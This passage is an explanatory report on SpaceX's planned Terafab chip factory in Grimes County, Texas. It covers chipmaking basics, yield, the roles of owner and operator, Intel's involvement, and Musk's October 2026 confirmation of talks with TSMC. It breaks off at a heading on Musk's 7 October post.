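# Elon Musk's October 2026 confirmation of talks with TSMC over the Terafab chip factory

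## What Terafab is and what it takes to run a chip factory

Terafab is a chip factory that SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and satellite company, plans to build in Grimes County, Texas. It would supply SpaceX and Tesla, the carmaker Musk also runs. On 3 October 2026 Musk confirmed that the project was in talks with Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the world's largest contract chipmaker. On 7 October he said that his own companies would build and operate the factory, and that TSMC might sublease part of it but would have no larger role. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chairman and chief executive, confirmed the talks on 15 October but told analysts that TSMC would have to run any factory that came out of them, as Zhang reported in *TSMC Weighs Texas Expansion, Confirms Talks With Musk's Terafab* (2026). Wei also said the talks had reached no firm conclusion.

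### From blank silicon to a finished chip

A fab is a factory that makes chips on wafers, which are thin discs of silicon. A foundry is a company that makes chips designed by other companies. TSMC works only as a foundry, with customers including Apple, Nvidia and AMD. Intel spent most of its history making only processors it designed itself, and later opened its fabs to outside customers. Tesla has so far designed the chips for its cars and paid foundries to make them.

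A foundry offers customers capacity at a particular process node, a generation of manufacturing technology with its own materials, sequence of steps and design rules. TSMC's newest node in mass production is N2, or "2-nanometre", a name that no longer corresponds to any measurement on the chip. Chips made on its successor, A14, should run 10 to 15% faster than those on N2 at the same power, or use 25 to 30% less power at the same speed. The similarly named 14A is a different node from Intel, a rival company. A customer cannot move a finished design between A14 and 14A without redoing much of the layout, because the design rules differ. Wei made this point on TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), repeating a customer's remark that choosing a technology is not like buying milk from 7-Eleven.

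The wafer arrives as a polished disc of very pure silicon, 30 centimetres across. It spends the next few months in the cleanroom, the dust-free space inside the fab. Filters constantly clean the air, staff wear full-body suits, and the wafers move between machines in sealed boxes. A particle far too small to see can ruin a chip because some of its parts are only tens of atoms wide.

Machines build the chip up in layers, and most layers go through much the same cycle. One machine lays down a thin film of metal or insulator, and another coats the film with a light-sensitive resist. In the next step, lithography, a scanner projects the pattern for that layer onto the wafer, and the light changes the resist wherever it lands. A chemical bath washes away the exposed resist and leaves the rest as a stencil. A reactive gas then etches the film wherever the stencil leaves it bare. The fab strips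 off the stencil, polishes the surface flat, measures the result and begins the next layer, which must line up with the one below to within a few nanometres (millionths of a millimetre). At some points a machine also fires atoms into the silicon to change how it conducts electricity. A leading-edge chip goes through more than a thousand such steps.

After the last layer of wiring is added, fine probes test every chip on the wafer electrically. A saw then cuts the wafer into individual chips, and those that passed go on to packaging, where machines mount each one on a base, add its external electrical connections and seal it for a final test. Packaging AI chips has become difficult because the processor has to sit right beside stacks of memory on a shared base. Wei said in July that TSMC's packaging capacity was so tight that it limited his customers' growth. Packaging can happen outside the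 fab, and a different company can do it.

### Yield, and why the operator decides it

Yield, the share of the chips on a wafer that work, matters so much because small errors multiply over a thousand steps. Suppose a wafer holds 90 large chips and costs $20,000 to process. If each of 1,000 steps spoils one chip in a thousand, the yield is 0.999 multiplied by itself a thousand times, or about 37%. That leaves 33 working chips at roughly $600 each. If each step spoils only one chip in ten thousand, the yield rises to 90%, leaving 81 working chips at roughly $250 each.

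The two fabs in this example could have identical machines. A handful of suppliers sell the scanners and etchers, and they will sell them to anyone with the money and an export licence. The machines don't come with the full recipe, which includes the gas flows, temperatures and timings for every step, or with the knowledge of how a small change at step 200 shows up as a dead chip at step 900. Engineers work that out by running wafers and tracing each failure back to a machine or setting that may have affected the wafer two months earlier. A landlord doesn't gain this knowledge, because it builds up within the operator, the company that runs the tools, the staff and the manufacturing process.

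On TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), Wei explained that the company puts its newest node in Taiwan first because production there has to work closely with research and development. TSMC's second Arizona fab shows how long it can take to get from a finished building to a working fab. The company said in April 2026 that construction was complete. In October, according to 张 in *台积电法说会*, a Chinese account of that month's earnings call, it was still installing tools and expected volume production in the third quarter of 2027. That gap is well over a year, even though TSMC has made chips at the fab's node, N3, in volume since late 2022.

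New nodes also take time to ramp up. N2 entered high-volume production at the end of 2025 with what TSMC called good yield, but it brought in only 3% of wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026 and 8% in the third. TSMC's gross margin fell by 1.3 percentage points in the third quarter, mainly because of the N2 ramp. Work on yield starts long before volume production. In July, about two years before A14's planned volume production, TSMC reported a yield of close to 90% on a test memory chip. Such a chip is a small and very regular circuit, so the first large processors at that node are unlikely to do as well.

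When an analyst asked about Terafab in April, Wei said that a new fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to ramp up, with "no shortcuts". In July he said that developing a node such as A14 and bringing it to volume production takes five to seven years. He has an obvious interest in saying this, since he was talking about a customer that wanted to make its own chips, but the Arizona schedule fits his numbers.

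Musk does not accept that experience matters so much. He told a Tesla fan event on 10 October that he had toured chip factories belonging to TSMC, Samsung and others and had seen no custom-made tools, and that Tesla, by contrast, excels at building its own production machinery. According to the Korean news report *TSMC 회장 "테라팹 운영은 우리가"…머스크에 선긋기* (박, 2026), the plan is therefore for Terafab to start with standard tools, modify them to process more wafers, and design new ones wherever a bottleneck appears. This may work for throughput but is less likely to work for yield, because engineers have to retune the recipe each time someone alters a tool, and a team new to the business would be doing that while still learning the original recipe.

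### The companies involved

SpaceX was founded in 2002 and runs the Starlink satellite internet network. It filed in May 2026 to sell shares to the public and now trades on Nasdaq, as Duprey notes in *Taiwan Semiconductor Wants In on SpaceX's Terafab* (2026). It also bought xAI, Musk's AI laboratory, which had already merged with the social network X. *SpaceX Files Its S-1* (2026), a breakdown of the share-sale filing, dates the purchase to 2 February 2026, and Axios linked it to a plan for data centres in orbit in *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). Shilov (2026) reported in *Elon Musk confirms discussions with TSMC about Terafab chipmaking collaboration* that Terafab would supply only Tesla, SpaceX and xAI. Because xAI is now part of SpaceX, that list covers two companies.

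In the same filing, SpaceX gave Terafab's goal as "one terawatt of compute hardware each year", made up of one type of chip for Tesla's vehicles and Optimus humanoid robots and another for SpaceX's computers in orbit. The terawatt refers to the electricity the chips would draw, which is about twice the average electricity consumption of the United States. Tom's Hardware reported that SpaceX told investors it expected to keep buying a significant portion of its computing hardware from outside suppliers and could not promise to meet Terafab's objectives on time "or at all".

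Tesla is a separate listed company, so Musk cannot simply commit it to a SpaceX factory. The two companies have a general framework. Under the filing quoted by Electrek (2026), each project, with its timeline and spending, would need its own negotiation and agreement, and neither Tesla nor Intel was obliged to stay. Tesla also buys from TSMC. Wei said in April that Tesla and Intel were both his customers and his competitors, and he called only Intel formidable.

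TSMC had revenue of $46.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and 79% of its wafer revenue came from nodes of 7 nanometres and below, which it classes as advanced. It has budgeted $60 to $64 billion for capital spending this year. Demand exceeds what TSMC can make, which helps explain why it would consider someone else's fab when it has so many of its own. Wei told analysts in October that TSMC did not want to leave business to others.

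Intel joined Terafab in April 2026. SpaceX expects Intel to contribute expertise in chip design, manufacturing and advanced packaging. Intel both designs and makes chips, and its foundry business competes directly with TSMC's.

Of these companies, only TSMC and Intel have run a leading-edge fab. SpaceX, Tesla and xAI have never run a fab of any kind. Samsung, which also makes chips for Tesla, is the only other company in the world that makes chips in volume at the newest nodes.

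### Four jobs that one company or several can do

TSMC normally owns its factory buildings and the tools inside them, develops the process technology and operates the production line. Different companies can fill these four roles, and the October statements are hard to follow without separating them.

Owning the building means holding the land, the shell, the cleanroom, and the power and water supply. At Terafab, SpaceX has this job. In *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, Cape Fear Advisors traced eight Texas state filings to the applicant TeraFab AI, LLC, whose only parent company is SpaceX. Musk's word "sublease" concerns this job, since a subtenant rents space.

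The tools are bought separately and usually account for most of a leading-edge fab's cost. Musk gave no terms for a sublease, so TSMC might rent an empty cleanroom and install its own machines, or rent one that SpaceX had already equipped. The second arrangement would conflict with his plan to rebuild the tools as he went along, because a tenant responsible for yield would want them left unchanged.

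A chipmaker can also get its process technology from another company. GlobalFoundries, an American foundry, licensed a 14-nanometre process from Samsung in 2014 and ran it in its own fab in New York State. Terafab was heading for a similar arrangement with Intel. According to Reuters, Musk said on Tesla's first-quarter earnings call that the factory would use Intel's 14A process. A licence provides the process as it exists at the time, but the licensee's staff still have to learn to make it work on their own production line. GlobalFoundries had already run fabs for years when it licensed Samsung's process.

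The operator handles everything else. It hires and directs the staff, sets the recipes, decides which wafers run on which machine, and is responsible when chips fail. In practice, the choice of operator also tends to determine the process technology. TSMC's nodes compete with Intel's, so TSMC is very unlikely to run Intel's 14A for anyone. Any part of Terafab that TSMC ran would almost certainly use a TSMC node.

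Wei's condition on 15 October applied only to the last of these jobs, operating the factory. According to 张, when Wei was asked whether TSMC would own and operate the fabs, he said that different arrangements were possible but that TSMC had to operate them. Eight days earlier, Musk had said that his own companies would both build and operate Terafab.

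## From the first proposal to a site in Texas, November 2025 to September 2026

### Musk's supply argument

Musk first proposed the factory at Tesla's annual shareholder meeting in November 2025. Tesla wanted to put its next processor, AI5, into cars, robots and data centres, and planned to buy it from TSMC and Samsung. Musk told shareholders that even under best-case projections of his suppliers' output, "it is still not enough". He saw no other way to get enough chips than to build "a gigantic chip fab", as Tom's Hardware reported in *Elon Musk says building his own 'TeraFab' chip fab may be the only answer*.

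TSMC calls a site a gigafab if it can start more than 100,000 wafers a month, and Musk said his would be "way bigger". But the fab he described at the time would have made 100,000 wafers a month (Tarre, 2026, *Musk floats Tesla 'terafab' chip plant & Intel talks*), the bottom of TSMC's gigafab range. He also wanted its chips to cost about a tenth as much to produce as Nvidia's Blackwell processors.

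Tesla already had suppliers, and in July 2025 it had signed a $16.5 billion contract with Samsung for AI6, the chip after AI5. Musk expected large volumes of AI5 in 2027 and of AI6 in mid-2028, both from existing fabs, and said that AI7 would need different fabs. The shortage he described was therefore several years away, and its size depended on how many robots, cars and data centres his companies went on to build. Nobody outside the companies can check that forecast, but his claim about supply is easier to check, and TSMC's own statements in 2026 support it. Still, a shortage would justify paying a foundry for more capacity as much as it would justify owning a fab.

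Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, responded at a TSMC event soon afterwards. He called advanced chipmaking "extremely hard" and said the difficulty went well beyond constructing the building, to "the engineering, the science, and the artistry" of what TSMC does. Huang has a commercial interest in the matter, since Nvidia depends on TSMC to make its chips and sells many of them to Musk's companies. But his view is consistent with how he has run Nvidia, which became the leading AI chip company without ever owning a fab.

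The nearest precedent for Musk's idea is Rapidus, a Japanese start-up that aims to make 2-nanometre chips in 2027. It expects to spend about ¥5 trillion ($32 billion) on a process and a fab. Rapidus licensed its transistor design from IBM, and research institutes such as Belgium's imec license similar technology to chipmakers. But Tom's Hardware explained that neither IBM nor these institutes can license the complete sequence of steps and settings that turns a transistor design into a working production line. A newcomer has to develop that sequence itself, which takes five years or more, or get it from one of the three companies that already have one. At the November meeting, Musk mentioned Intel and said that he had signed nothing but that a discussion was probably worth having.

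### The March launch and the terawatt target

Musk launched the project on 21 March 2026 at a disused power station in Austin, with Texas governor Greg Abbott in the audience. "We either build the Terafab or we don't have the chips," he said, as Carlson and Grush (2026) reported in *Musk says Tesla, SpaceX, xAI chip project to kick off in Texas*. Tesla and SpaceX would run the project together, starting with an "advanced technology fab" in Austin that could make and test any kind of chip. Musk had said earlier that a bigger fab would follow a small one.

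EVXL's *Tesla and SpaceX Launch Terafab Chip Factory in Austin With No Timeline* (2026), citing Reuters, placed the site on the North Campus of Giga Texas, Tesla's car factory, and estimated the cost at $20 billion to $25 billion. SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk announces ambitious $20B Terafab project to manufacture chips* (2026) gives $20 billion in its title and $25 billion in its first sentence. Musk gave no dates for construction or output.

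He did give the target of one terawatt, or 1,000 gigawatts, of computing a year. This unit measures the electricity the chips draw, not how much calculation they do. If engineers doubled the work a chip does per watt, Terafab could deliver twice as much computing and its output would still be one terawatt.

Musk estimated the world's output of AI chips at about 20 gigawatts a year, according to the hardware site 3DTested, and said this was about 2% of what his companies would eventually need. That implies a need of about 1,000 gigawatts a year. To meet it, Terafab would have to make about 50 times as many AI chips, measured by power, as all existing factories combined. Musk assigned 100 to 200 gigawatts of the total to uses on Earth, five to ten times current world output, and the rest to orbit.

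SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), an updated version of its share-sale filing, puts the combined capacity of its Colossus data centres in and around Memphis at about one gigawatt. SpaceX believes these are the largest AI training clusters on Earth. At full output, Terafab would make enough chips each year to fill a thousand complexes of that size.

If each large processor and its memory together draw one kilowatt, the terawatt target requires a billion processors. At 81 working chips per wafer, the figure for the high-yield fab in the earlier example, that takes about 12.3 million wafers a year, or just over a million a month. By June people were quoting one million wafers a month as Terafab's planned capacity, ten times what Musk had described in November. That is ten times the threshold for a gigafab, before counting wafers for the memory chips that Musk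 also wants to make there.

Launching the chips would also be difficult. SpaceX calculated that sending 100 gigawatts of computing into orbit each year would mean lifting about a million tonnes, at 100 kilowatts per tonne. Even if Musk used 200 gigawatts of the terawatt on the ground, the remaining 800 would weigh eight million tonnes. The current version of Starship, SpaceX's largest rocket, should carry 100 tonnes, so SpaceX would need 80,000 launches a year, or about 220 a day. By March 2026, it had put about 7,400 tonnes into orbit in total. The company calls the terawatt a "long-term goal", and it is a poor guide to what SpaceX might build in Texas this decade.

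### Intel joins, and brings a node

Musk had said the fab would make 2-nanometre chips, but none of his companies had a process for making them. On 7 April Intel announced on X that it was joining the project. It offered its skills in design, manufacturing and packaging, as well as help to "refactor" fab technology, without explaining the term. Lip-Bu Tan, Intel's chief executive, wrote in his own post that Musk had a record of reimagining entire industries.

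Intel published no press release or securities filing alongside the posts, as Tom's Hardware noted in *Intel joins Elon Musk's TeraFab project* (2026). It also didn't say where the work would happen. Musk's companies were hiring managers to build a new fab in Texas, but Intel's wording could equally describe making the chips in its own fabs and selling them to Musk's companies. Two weeks later, Intel described itself in its quarterly results as a "strategic partner" in Terafab. Cape Fear Advisors found that, as of early July, Intel had told the US securities regulator nothing else about the project. A binding contract of any size would probably have led to more disclosure. But Intel reaffirmed its commitment in October.

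Musk told analysts on 22 April that he expected Intel's 14A, the process he had chosen for Terafab, to be ready by the time the factory scaled up. Intel was still developing it. Customers had an early version of the process design kit, the rules and models engineers need to lay out a chip, and Intel planned to release a fuller one in October 2026. It scheduled risk production, the first customer wafers made on an unproven process, for 2028 and high-volume production for 2029, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Elon's Terafab Is Moving at "Light Speed"* (2026). Intel's finance chief had acknowledged difficulties with 18A, the previous process, but insisted that 14A was on track.

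Musk was also aiming for 2029, when Terafab's first trial run would produce 3,000 wafers a month, as Mujtaba reported in *Elon Musk Tells TSMC's CEO That Terafab Wouldn't Exist*. The two schedules fit together only if neither slips. Even if both hold, new workers in Texas would be learning 14A while Intel was still bringing it to high volume in its own fabs, so they would have little established practice to copy.

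Intel also had reason to want the deal. Tan had said in 2025 that he would go ahead with 14A only if he found a "meaningful external customer" whose orders would justify the investment. Musk needed a process node, so both sides could gain from announcing a partnership well before committing money to it.

According to *Exclusive-SpaceX targets in-house GPUs as it warns investors of chip supply, costs* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Star, it was unclear whether Intel or Musk's companies would handle the manufacturing technology inside the fab. The issue behind the dispute with TSMC that surfaced in October was therefore already unresolved in the April arrangement with Intel.

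Besides Intel, Musk's staff contacted the toolmakers Applied Materials, Tokyo Electron and Lam Research that month, according to a Bloomberg report summarised by TrendForce in *TSMC on Terafab* (2026). They also spoke to Samsung, which suggested that Tesla take more capacity at the fab Samsung was building in Taylor, Texas. This was the obvious alternative to Terafab, because Samsung was an experienced operator, the building was already under construction, and Tesla wanted more chips. But it would not have given Musk his own factory, and it could have covered only a small part of a terawatt.

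### The April exchange with TSMC

TSMC held its quarterly call on 16 April, nine days after Intel's announcement. Gokul Hariharan, an analyst at JPMorgan, asked Wei what he thought of Terafab and how he would win Tesla back. Wei answered that Tesla had never left. He repeated that there were no shortcuts and listed what a foundry needs: better technology than its rivals, excellent manufacturing, customers' trust and, "most of all", service. Hariharan then suggested that customers were looking elsewhere mainly because TSMC had too little capacity. Wei did not dispute this, and said that capacity was very tight and that TSMC was building as fast as it could, with new N3 fabs to open in Taiwan and Arizona in 2027 and in Japan in 2028.

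Wei thus accepted much of Musk's premise but rejected his remedy. By Wei's estimates, a fab that broke ground at the end of 2026 would reach full production between late 2029 and late 2031. All three of TSMC's new N3 fabs should be running before then. When another analyst asked whether TSMC might spend more to keep customers from moving to rivals, Wei said he planned capacity only around customer demand.

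Musk replied on 17 April, according to Internet Info Agency (2026). He said SpaceX and Tesla would remain major customers of TSMC and were not its competitors in the normal sense, because Terafab would supply only their own needs. He added that he would not have to build it if TSMC could make the "staggeringly" large number of chips he required. The distinction is partly fair, because a Terafab that sells nothing to outsiders cannot take Apple's or Nvidia's orders from TSMC, but it could still take Tesla's. Musk gave up little by promising to keep buying from TSMC, since Tesla needed TSMC and Samsung for AI5 and AI6 regardless of what happened in Texas.

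Culpium, a chip industry newsletter, raised the more cynical possibility in *TSMC to Musk* that the whole project was a "massive headfake" to push TSMC into expanding faster. If so, Culpium said, Wei was not fooled. The approaches to toolmakers are slight evidence against this theory, but a company that was bluffing would also have wanted TSMC to hear about them.

Wei was still dismissive on 4 June, when a shareholder at TSMC's annual meeting asked him about a plant making a million wafers a month. "I would say only 'good luck'," he answered, adding that it would take a long time, as KrASIA reported in *TSMC "not afraid of competition" as CEO wishes Elon Musk good luck*. He was warmer about Intel, still one of TSMC's ten largest customers, but said TSMC would keep protecting its intellectual property and trade secrets, which would be awkward in a factory where both companies had staff and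 tools.

### What SpaceX told investors

SpaceX made its share-sale filing public on 20 May, but the filing lacked much of the detail that was also missing from Musk's presentation. The general framework with Tesla left every project, deadline and budget to later talks. According to the passages quoted in Electrek's *SpaceX S-1 reveals Tesla's Terafab deal is far from done* (2026), Terafab was in the "very early stages", and the two companies had not settled the financial terms, the intellectual property rights or how long the collaboration would last. The lack of agreement on intellectual property is serious for a chip factory because whoever owns the manufacturing process that the engineers develop can use it at the next fab. An outside partner will want to know who the owner is before sending its own engineers.

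Electrek concluded that Musk had rushed out the announcement to give investors something impressive before the share sale. The timing fits, but risk warnings in such filings are always gloomy because lawyers write them to protect the company from lawsuits. The attachments to SpaceX's filing are better evidence, because US rules require a company selling shares to attach its important contracts and Cape Fear Advisors found no Terafab agreement there. Tesla had not used the word Terafab in any securities filing by 7 July.

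SpaceX said the project would protect it against future chip shortages, supply chips designed for conditions in space and possibly cut costs. It expected to start launching computing satellites as early as 2028, but Terafab would not start making chips until about 2029, so the first satellites would have to carry chips from another company's fab. SpaceX warned that its plans for orbit needed "significantly more" AI chips than it could currently get, as Tom's Hardware reported, and that it had no long-term contracts with many of its direct chip suppliers. It therefore had good reason to talk to TSMC even if the Texas project went to plan.

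### From Austin to Grimes County

By then the project had a different location. In May SpaceX applied for tax relief in Grimes County, a rural area north-west of Houston and well east of Austin. The county's public notice listed a cost of $55 billion for the initial phases and $119 billion if SpaceX built every phase. The higher figure was about six times the $20 billion given for the Austin plan in March.

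The project probably moved because the new plan is so large that it would be hard to accommodate beside a car factory in Austin. The county agreement covers gas-fired power plants and AI facilities as well as chip fabs, and the campus would generate its own electricity off the grid. Water rights linked to the nearby Gibbons Creek Reservoir allow the consumption of up to 3.2 billion gallons a year, several times what a large chip plant uses.

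On 3 June the county commissioners voted 4–1 for the tax deal, as Texas Border Business reported in *SpaceX's Proposed $55 Billion Terafab Project Moves Forward in Texas*. The deal contained the project's first signed commitments, which were much smaller than the headline figures. SpaceX agreed to invest $5 billion by the end of 2030, though an allowance lowers the minimum to $4.5 billion, and to create 1,800 jobs by the end of 2035. It would pay the county $20 million a year in place of property taxes from 2027 to 2036, plus $10 million by 2 August 2026.

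SpaceX can also leave the agreement on 30 days' notice for any reason. Cape Fear Advisors calculated in July that leaving would cost it only the $10 million, because the repayment clause covers past tax relief and there was nothing on the site to tax yet. Leaving becomes more expensive as the campus grows, but for now it is so cheap that the agreement does little to rule out Culpium's theory of a bluff.

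Abbott announced the project on 6 August. In *Governor Abbott Announces SpaceX Expansion In Grimes County* (2026), the Office of the Texas Governor put the first phase at more than $16.8 billion and 3,000 jobs, with a $30 million state grant. The finished facility would cover 100 million square feet, or about nine square kilometres, and Musk promised "logic, memory, and advanced packaging all under one roof". Abbott did not mention the smaller fab that Musk had promised Austin in March. Manufacturing Dive reported that state records showed construction starting in 2026. On 3 December, Graves (2026) reported in *SpaceX TeraFab breaks ground in Grimes County as construction permits advance* that SpaceX had filed for permits. The first-phase figures had not changed by then.

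The governor's $16.8 billion figure is smaller than the county's numbers because it covers only the first of the four phases in SpaceX's applications for state tax relief. The applications also forecast that taxable property on the site will be worth only $40 million in 2026 and $176 million a year later, before jumping to $4.2 billion in 2028 and $10.7 billion the year after that. Taxable value peaks in 2032 for the second phase, 2035 for the third and 2037 for the fourth. These values understate spending because they fall as equipment ages, but they show that SpaceX expected very little to be on the site before 2028.

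Even $119 billion would not be enough to reach a terawatt. TSMC is spending $165 billion in Arizona on six fabs, two packaging plants and a research centre, and Tom's Hardware expected the site to pass 100,000 wafers a month. At that price, $119 billion would buy capacity for roughly 72,000 wafers a month, and the first phase would buy roughly 10,000. Capacity for a million wafers a month would cost about $1.65 trillion. Musk could build more cheaply than TSMC, and the Arizona site may end up making well over 100,000 wafers a month, but neither would make up the difference.

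The day after Abbott's announcement, Benzinga's *Elon Musk Says SpaceX Will Consume Three Times More Terafab AI Compute* (2026) reported Musk's "very approximate guess" that SpaceX would take about three-quarters of the output and Tesla the rest.

Tesla had meanwhile hired the project's first named leader, Gary Jiang, who joined on 30 June as "Director, Terafab". He had spent 17 years in manufacturing at Intel, where he ran tool installation and the production ramp for 18A. He had the right experience, but a leading-edge fab needs many hundreds of engineers with similar experience, and nearly all such engineers work for TSMC, Samsung or Intel.

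## 3 October: Musk confirms the talks

### Culpan's report

In April the newsletter Culpium had raised the possibility that Terafab was a bluff to make TSMC expand faster. Its author, Tim Culpan, used to cover Taiwan's technology industry for Bloomberg. On 2 October, only four months after Wei had publicly wished Musk "good luck", Culpan reported that TSMC was exploring ways to help run the project's factories. He thought TSMC would most likely own and operate one itself, but cautioned that plans could still change.

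东方财富网's *马斯克回应！Terafab与台积电谈上了 此前已牵手英特尔* (2026), a Chinese financial news report that treated the story as a leak, gave more detail about the financial terms. TSMC would own and run a new fab, and Terafab would take a stake in it, commit to buying its chips for years, or both.

Under a purchase guarantee, the customer pays for an agreed number of wafers even if it doesn't need them. This matters to a foundry because most of a fab's costs are fixed. The day before Culpan's report, Stan (2026), in *TSMC eyes a multibillion-dollar Texas campus for more AI chips*, put the cost of each fab on a possible TSMC campus in Texas at $20 billion or more. If TSMC wrote off $20 billion over five years, as it does with machinery, the fab would cost it $4 billion a year even if it made no chips. Musk's forecasts depend on robots and orbital data centres that his companies have yet to produce in volume. If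 that demand never came, a guarantee would shift the loss from TSMC to Musk's companies. It would also commit them far more firmly than the Grimes County tax deal, which SpaceX could have left in July for $10 million.

The same Chinese report described an alternative in which Terafab held the majority of the shares and TSMC put in less money but contributed technology and operating experience. *AI算力硬合作，马斯克还是更相信中国制造* (田, 2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, reports instead that SpaceX would hold the majority and TSMC would run the fab. The difference is large because an operator makes the decisions itself, while a company can contribute experience by sending advisers, whose advice Musk's managers could ignore.

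田 compared the arrangement in which TSMC owns the fab to TSMC's joint ventures in Japan and Germany, where local partners brought capital and demand. TSMC holds at least 70% of both ventures and runs the fabs, while customers such as Sony and Bosch hold small stakes. A minority stake would be more unusual, though TSMC has one in SSMC, a Singapore venture that the Dutch chipmaker NXP controls. SSMC makes chips on small wafers with processes that are decades old, so TSMC risks far less by sharing them than it would at a fab running N2.

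田 also listed a lighter form of cooperation, in which TSMC would share some of its process, yield experience and training while Terafab built up its own organisation. This would suit Musk, but TSMC seems to have little reason to agree. It would be teaching a large customer how to stop buying from it, and Wei had told shareholders in June that the company would keep protecting its trade secrets. 田 described all of these arrangements as outside speculation, and none of them was the sublease that Musk suggested a few days later.

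### Musk's reply

Musk responded to the reports on X on Saturday 3 October. Zhang quoted him as writing, "Just discussions, but something may come of it."

Musk's confirmation is good evidence that talks were taking place, because he was in a position to know, but it is not evidence for anything else in Culpan's report. Musk did not say who would own or operate a fab, which process node it would use, when it might open or what either side would pay. He neither disputed nor endorsed Culpan's account, and on 7 October he rejected the idea that TSMC would run Terafab.

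He also left it unclear which factory the talks were about. According to 东方财富网, TSMC was thinking of Terafab as a major customer for its future fabs in Texas, and people familiar with the plan for a TSMC campus said it was connected to Terafab. The talks could therefore have been about a TSMC fab inside the Grimes County complex or about chips from a TSMC factory elsewhere in the state. The second would be fairly ordinary, because Tesla already buys chips from TSMC.

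Musk had spoken of Intel in similar terms five months before it joined the project, so "just discussions" may be less dismissive than it sounds. No binding contract with Intel has come to light since. Musk's discussions can apparently lead to an announcement fairly quickly, but a firm commitment can take much longer.

Musk's reason for building Terafab was TSMC's limited output, so 田 found it a little awkward that he was now negotiating with the company. The talks are easier to reconcile with that reason than they first appear, because TSMC's output depends on both fabs and people who know how to run them. Musk can help with the fabs by providing land, power and money, but he has very few of the people. TSMC has them, although it also needs them for its own new fabs in Taiwan, Arizona and Japan, and a Texas fab would compete for the same engineers.

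The news also fits Culpium's theory that Musk was bluffing, since a bluffer would have wanted talks about a TSMC-run fab in Texas. But the talks would be just as useful to someone who sincerely meant to build a factory and had discovered how hard it was to staff, so they do little to show whether he was bluffing.

### TSMC's silence

Shilov noted TSMC's public silence on 3 October, and 田 reported the next day that the company had still not replied. *TSMC breaks silence on Musk's Terafab* (Chen, 2026) reports that TSMC first publicly acknowledged the talks on 15 October. Until then, the only on-the-record confirmation came from Musk, and nobody at TSMC had publicly accepted or corrected Culpan's account of what the company wanted.

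TSMC's silence probably means little. Listed companies tend to avoid comment in the weeks before they publish results, and TSMC's were due on 15 October. The company also had to think about its other customers. Apple, Nvidia and AMD compete for its capacity, and they would want to know whether a deal would put Musk ahead of them.

### Two claims that Musk did not make on 3 October

The headline of Shilov's Tom's Hardware article that day followed Musk's confirmation with the claims that Intel was "the only other named partner" and that Terafab would "exclusively supply" Tesla, SpaceX and xAI. Musk's post contained neither claim, but readers could easily assume from the headline that he had confirmed both.

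The statement about Intel is a reporter's count of the companies involved. 田 also counted Intel as the only formally named partner, and likewise presented this as background. Musk said in April that Terafab would use Intel's 14A process, which made Intel a partner without ruling out others.

The headline's count of partners seems to be right. Musk's staff had approached Samsung and several toolmakers in the spring, and TrendForce relayed a report that they had also contacted equipment suppliers and fab builders in Taiwan. None of these approaches had led to an announced partnership. Musk thanked Samsung, TSMC and the memory maker Micron at the March launch, but as his existing suppliers. The word "other" in the headline is misleading because it implies that TSMC is a partner too, when Musk had confirmed only that the companies were talking.

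The claim about exclusive supply is older and closer to things Musk has said. In November 2025 DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology news service, reported that he wanted fabs "dedicated to his companies" (the reporter's words) so that he could rely less on TSMC. Musk gave his own reasons at the launch in March. Wccftech's *elon musk unveils terafab the next step towards a galactic civilization* quotes him as saying that there was a maximum rate at which his suppliers were comfortable expanding, that this was much slower than he would like, and that "we need the chips".

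This explains why he wanted a factory, but it does not rule out selling to others. The same is true of *Inside Terafab* (Yu, 2026), which in August described the complex as a way to secure the computing capacity that Tesla, SpaceX and xAI needed. A company can build a factory for its own use and later open it to outside customers, as Intel did.

Two of Musk's other statements come closer to exclusivity. In April he said Terafab would serve only his companies' own needs, and in August he guessed at a split of the output between SpaceX and Tesla that left nothing for outsiders. "Exclusively" was Shilov's word on 3 October, but it was a fair summary of the plan Musk had described over the previous six months.

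This was still only a plan, and Musk had described it when he expected his own companies to run the whole factory. He did not say on 3 October whether it would apply to space that TSMC used. If it did, TSMC could not make chips there for Apple or Nvidia.

### What the news meant for Intel

Intel had the most to lose from the talks because Tan needed outside customers like Musk for 14A, though no order from Musk had been made public. According to 田, Culpium reported that TSMC would use its own process if it took part, as operators usually do, and that Terafab might then not use 14A.

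TSMC could also offer a process with a longer production record. 田 reported that SpaceX had begun clearing the site, planned to start large-scale construction in December 2026 and hoped to complete the first phase by the end of 2028. He expected Intel to begin risk production on 14A in about 2027 and volume production in about 2028, but 24/7 Wall St. reported a schedule one year later for both. On the later schedule, SpaceX could finish the building before Intel was making 14A chips in volume anywhere. TSMC's N2 would by then have been in volume production for about three years, during which its engineers would have been raising the yield.

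That makes TSMC a useful hedge for Musk. It also strengthens his position in any negotiation with Intel over price or priority, even if he never signs with TSMC.

田 thought Intel could accept this because Terafab was too big for a single supplier. That is certainly true at a terawatt a year, but much less convincing for the factory SpaceX might build this decade. The first phase would produce roughly 10,000 wafers a month at TSMC's Arizona costs. If SpaceX divided that output between Intel's process and TSMC's, its designers would have to lay out each chip twice or assign different chips to different processes, and engineers would have fewer wafers to learn from on each production line. Intel would have good reason to worry about being left for a later phase that might never be built.

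Culpium also raised the possibility of a mixture. As 田 described it, Intel would supply 14A for the front end, where machines build the circuits on the wafer, and TSMC would help run the factory, improve yield and package the chips. Engineers improve yield by studying and changing the front-end process, so Intel would have to show its recipe in detail to TSMC, its strongest rival. TSMC could package the finished chips without seeing the recipe, but it already lacked enough packaging capacity for its existing customers, and packaging was one of the things Intel had offered to bring to Terafab.

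Intel and TSMC already divide work the other way round for Lunar Lake, a line of laptop processors that Intel launched in 2024. TSMC makes the piece of silicon containing the processor cores, and Intel packages it with the other parts. Intel could also package chips that TSMC made in Texas. This would keep Intel in the project and earn it some money, but it would not help 14A.

东方财富网 said that cooperation between Intel and Terafab had made limited progress, but did not explain why. This is consistent with how little Intel had told its investors about the project since April. Shilov (2026) reported in *Musk rejects rumors of TSMC takeover of Terafab* that Intel had publicly reaffirmed its 14A role by 7 October.

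## 7 to 15 October: each side says it must run the factory

### Musk's post

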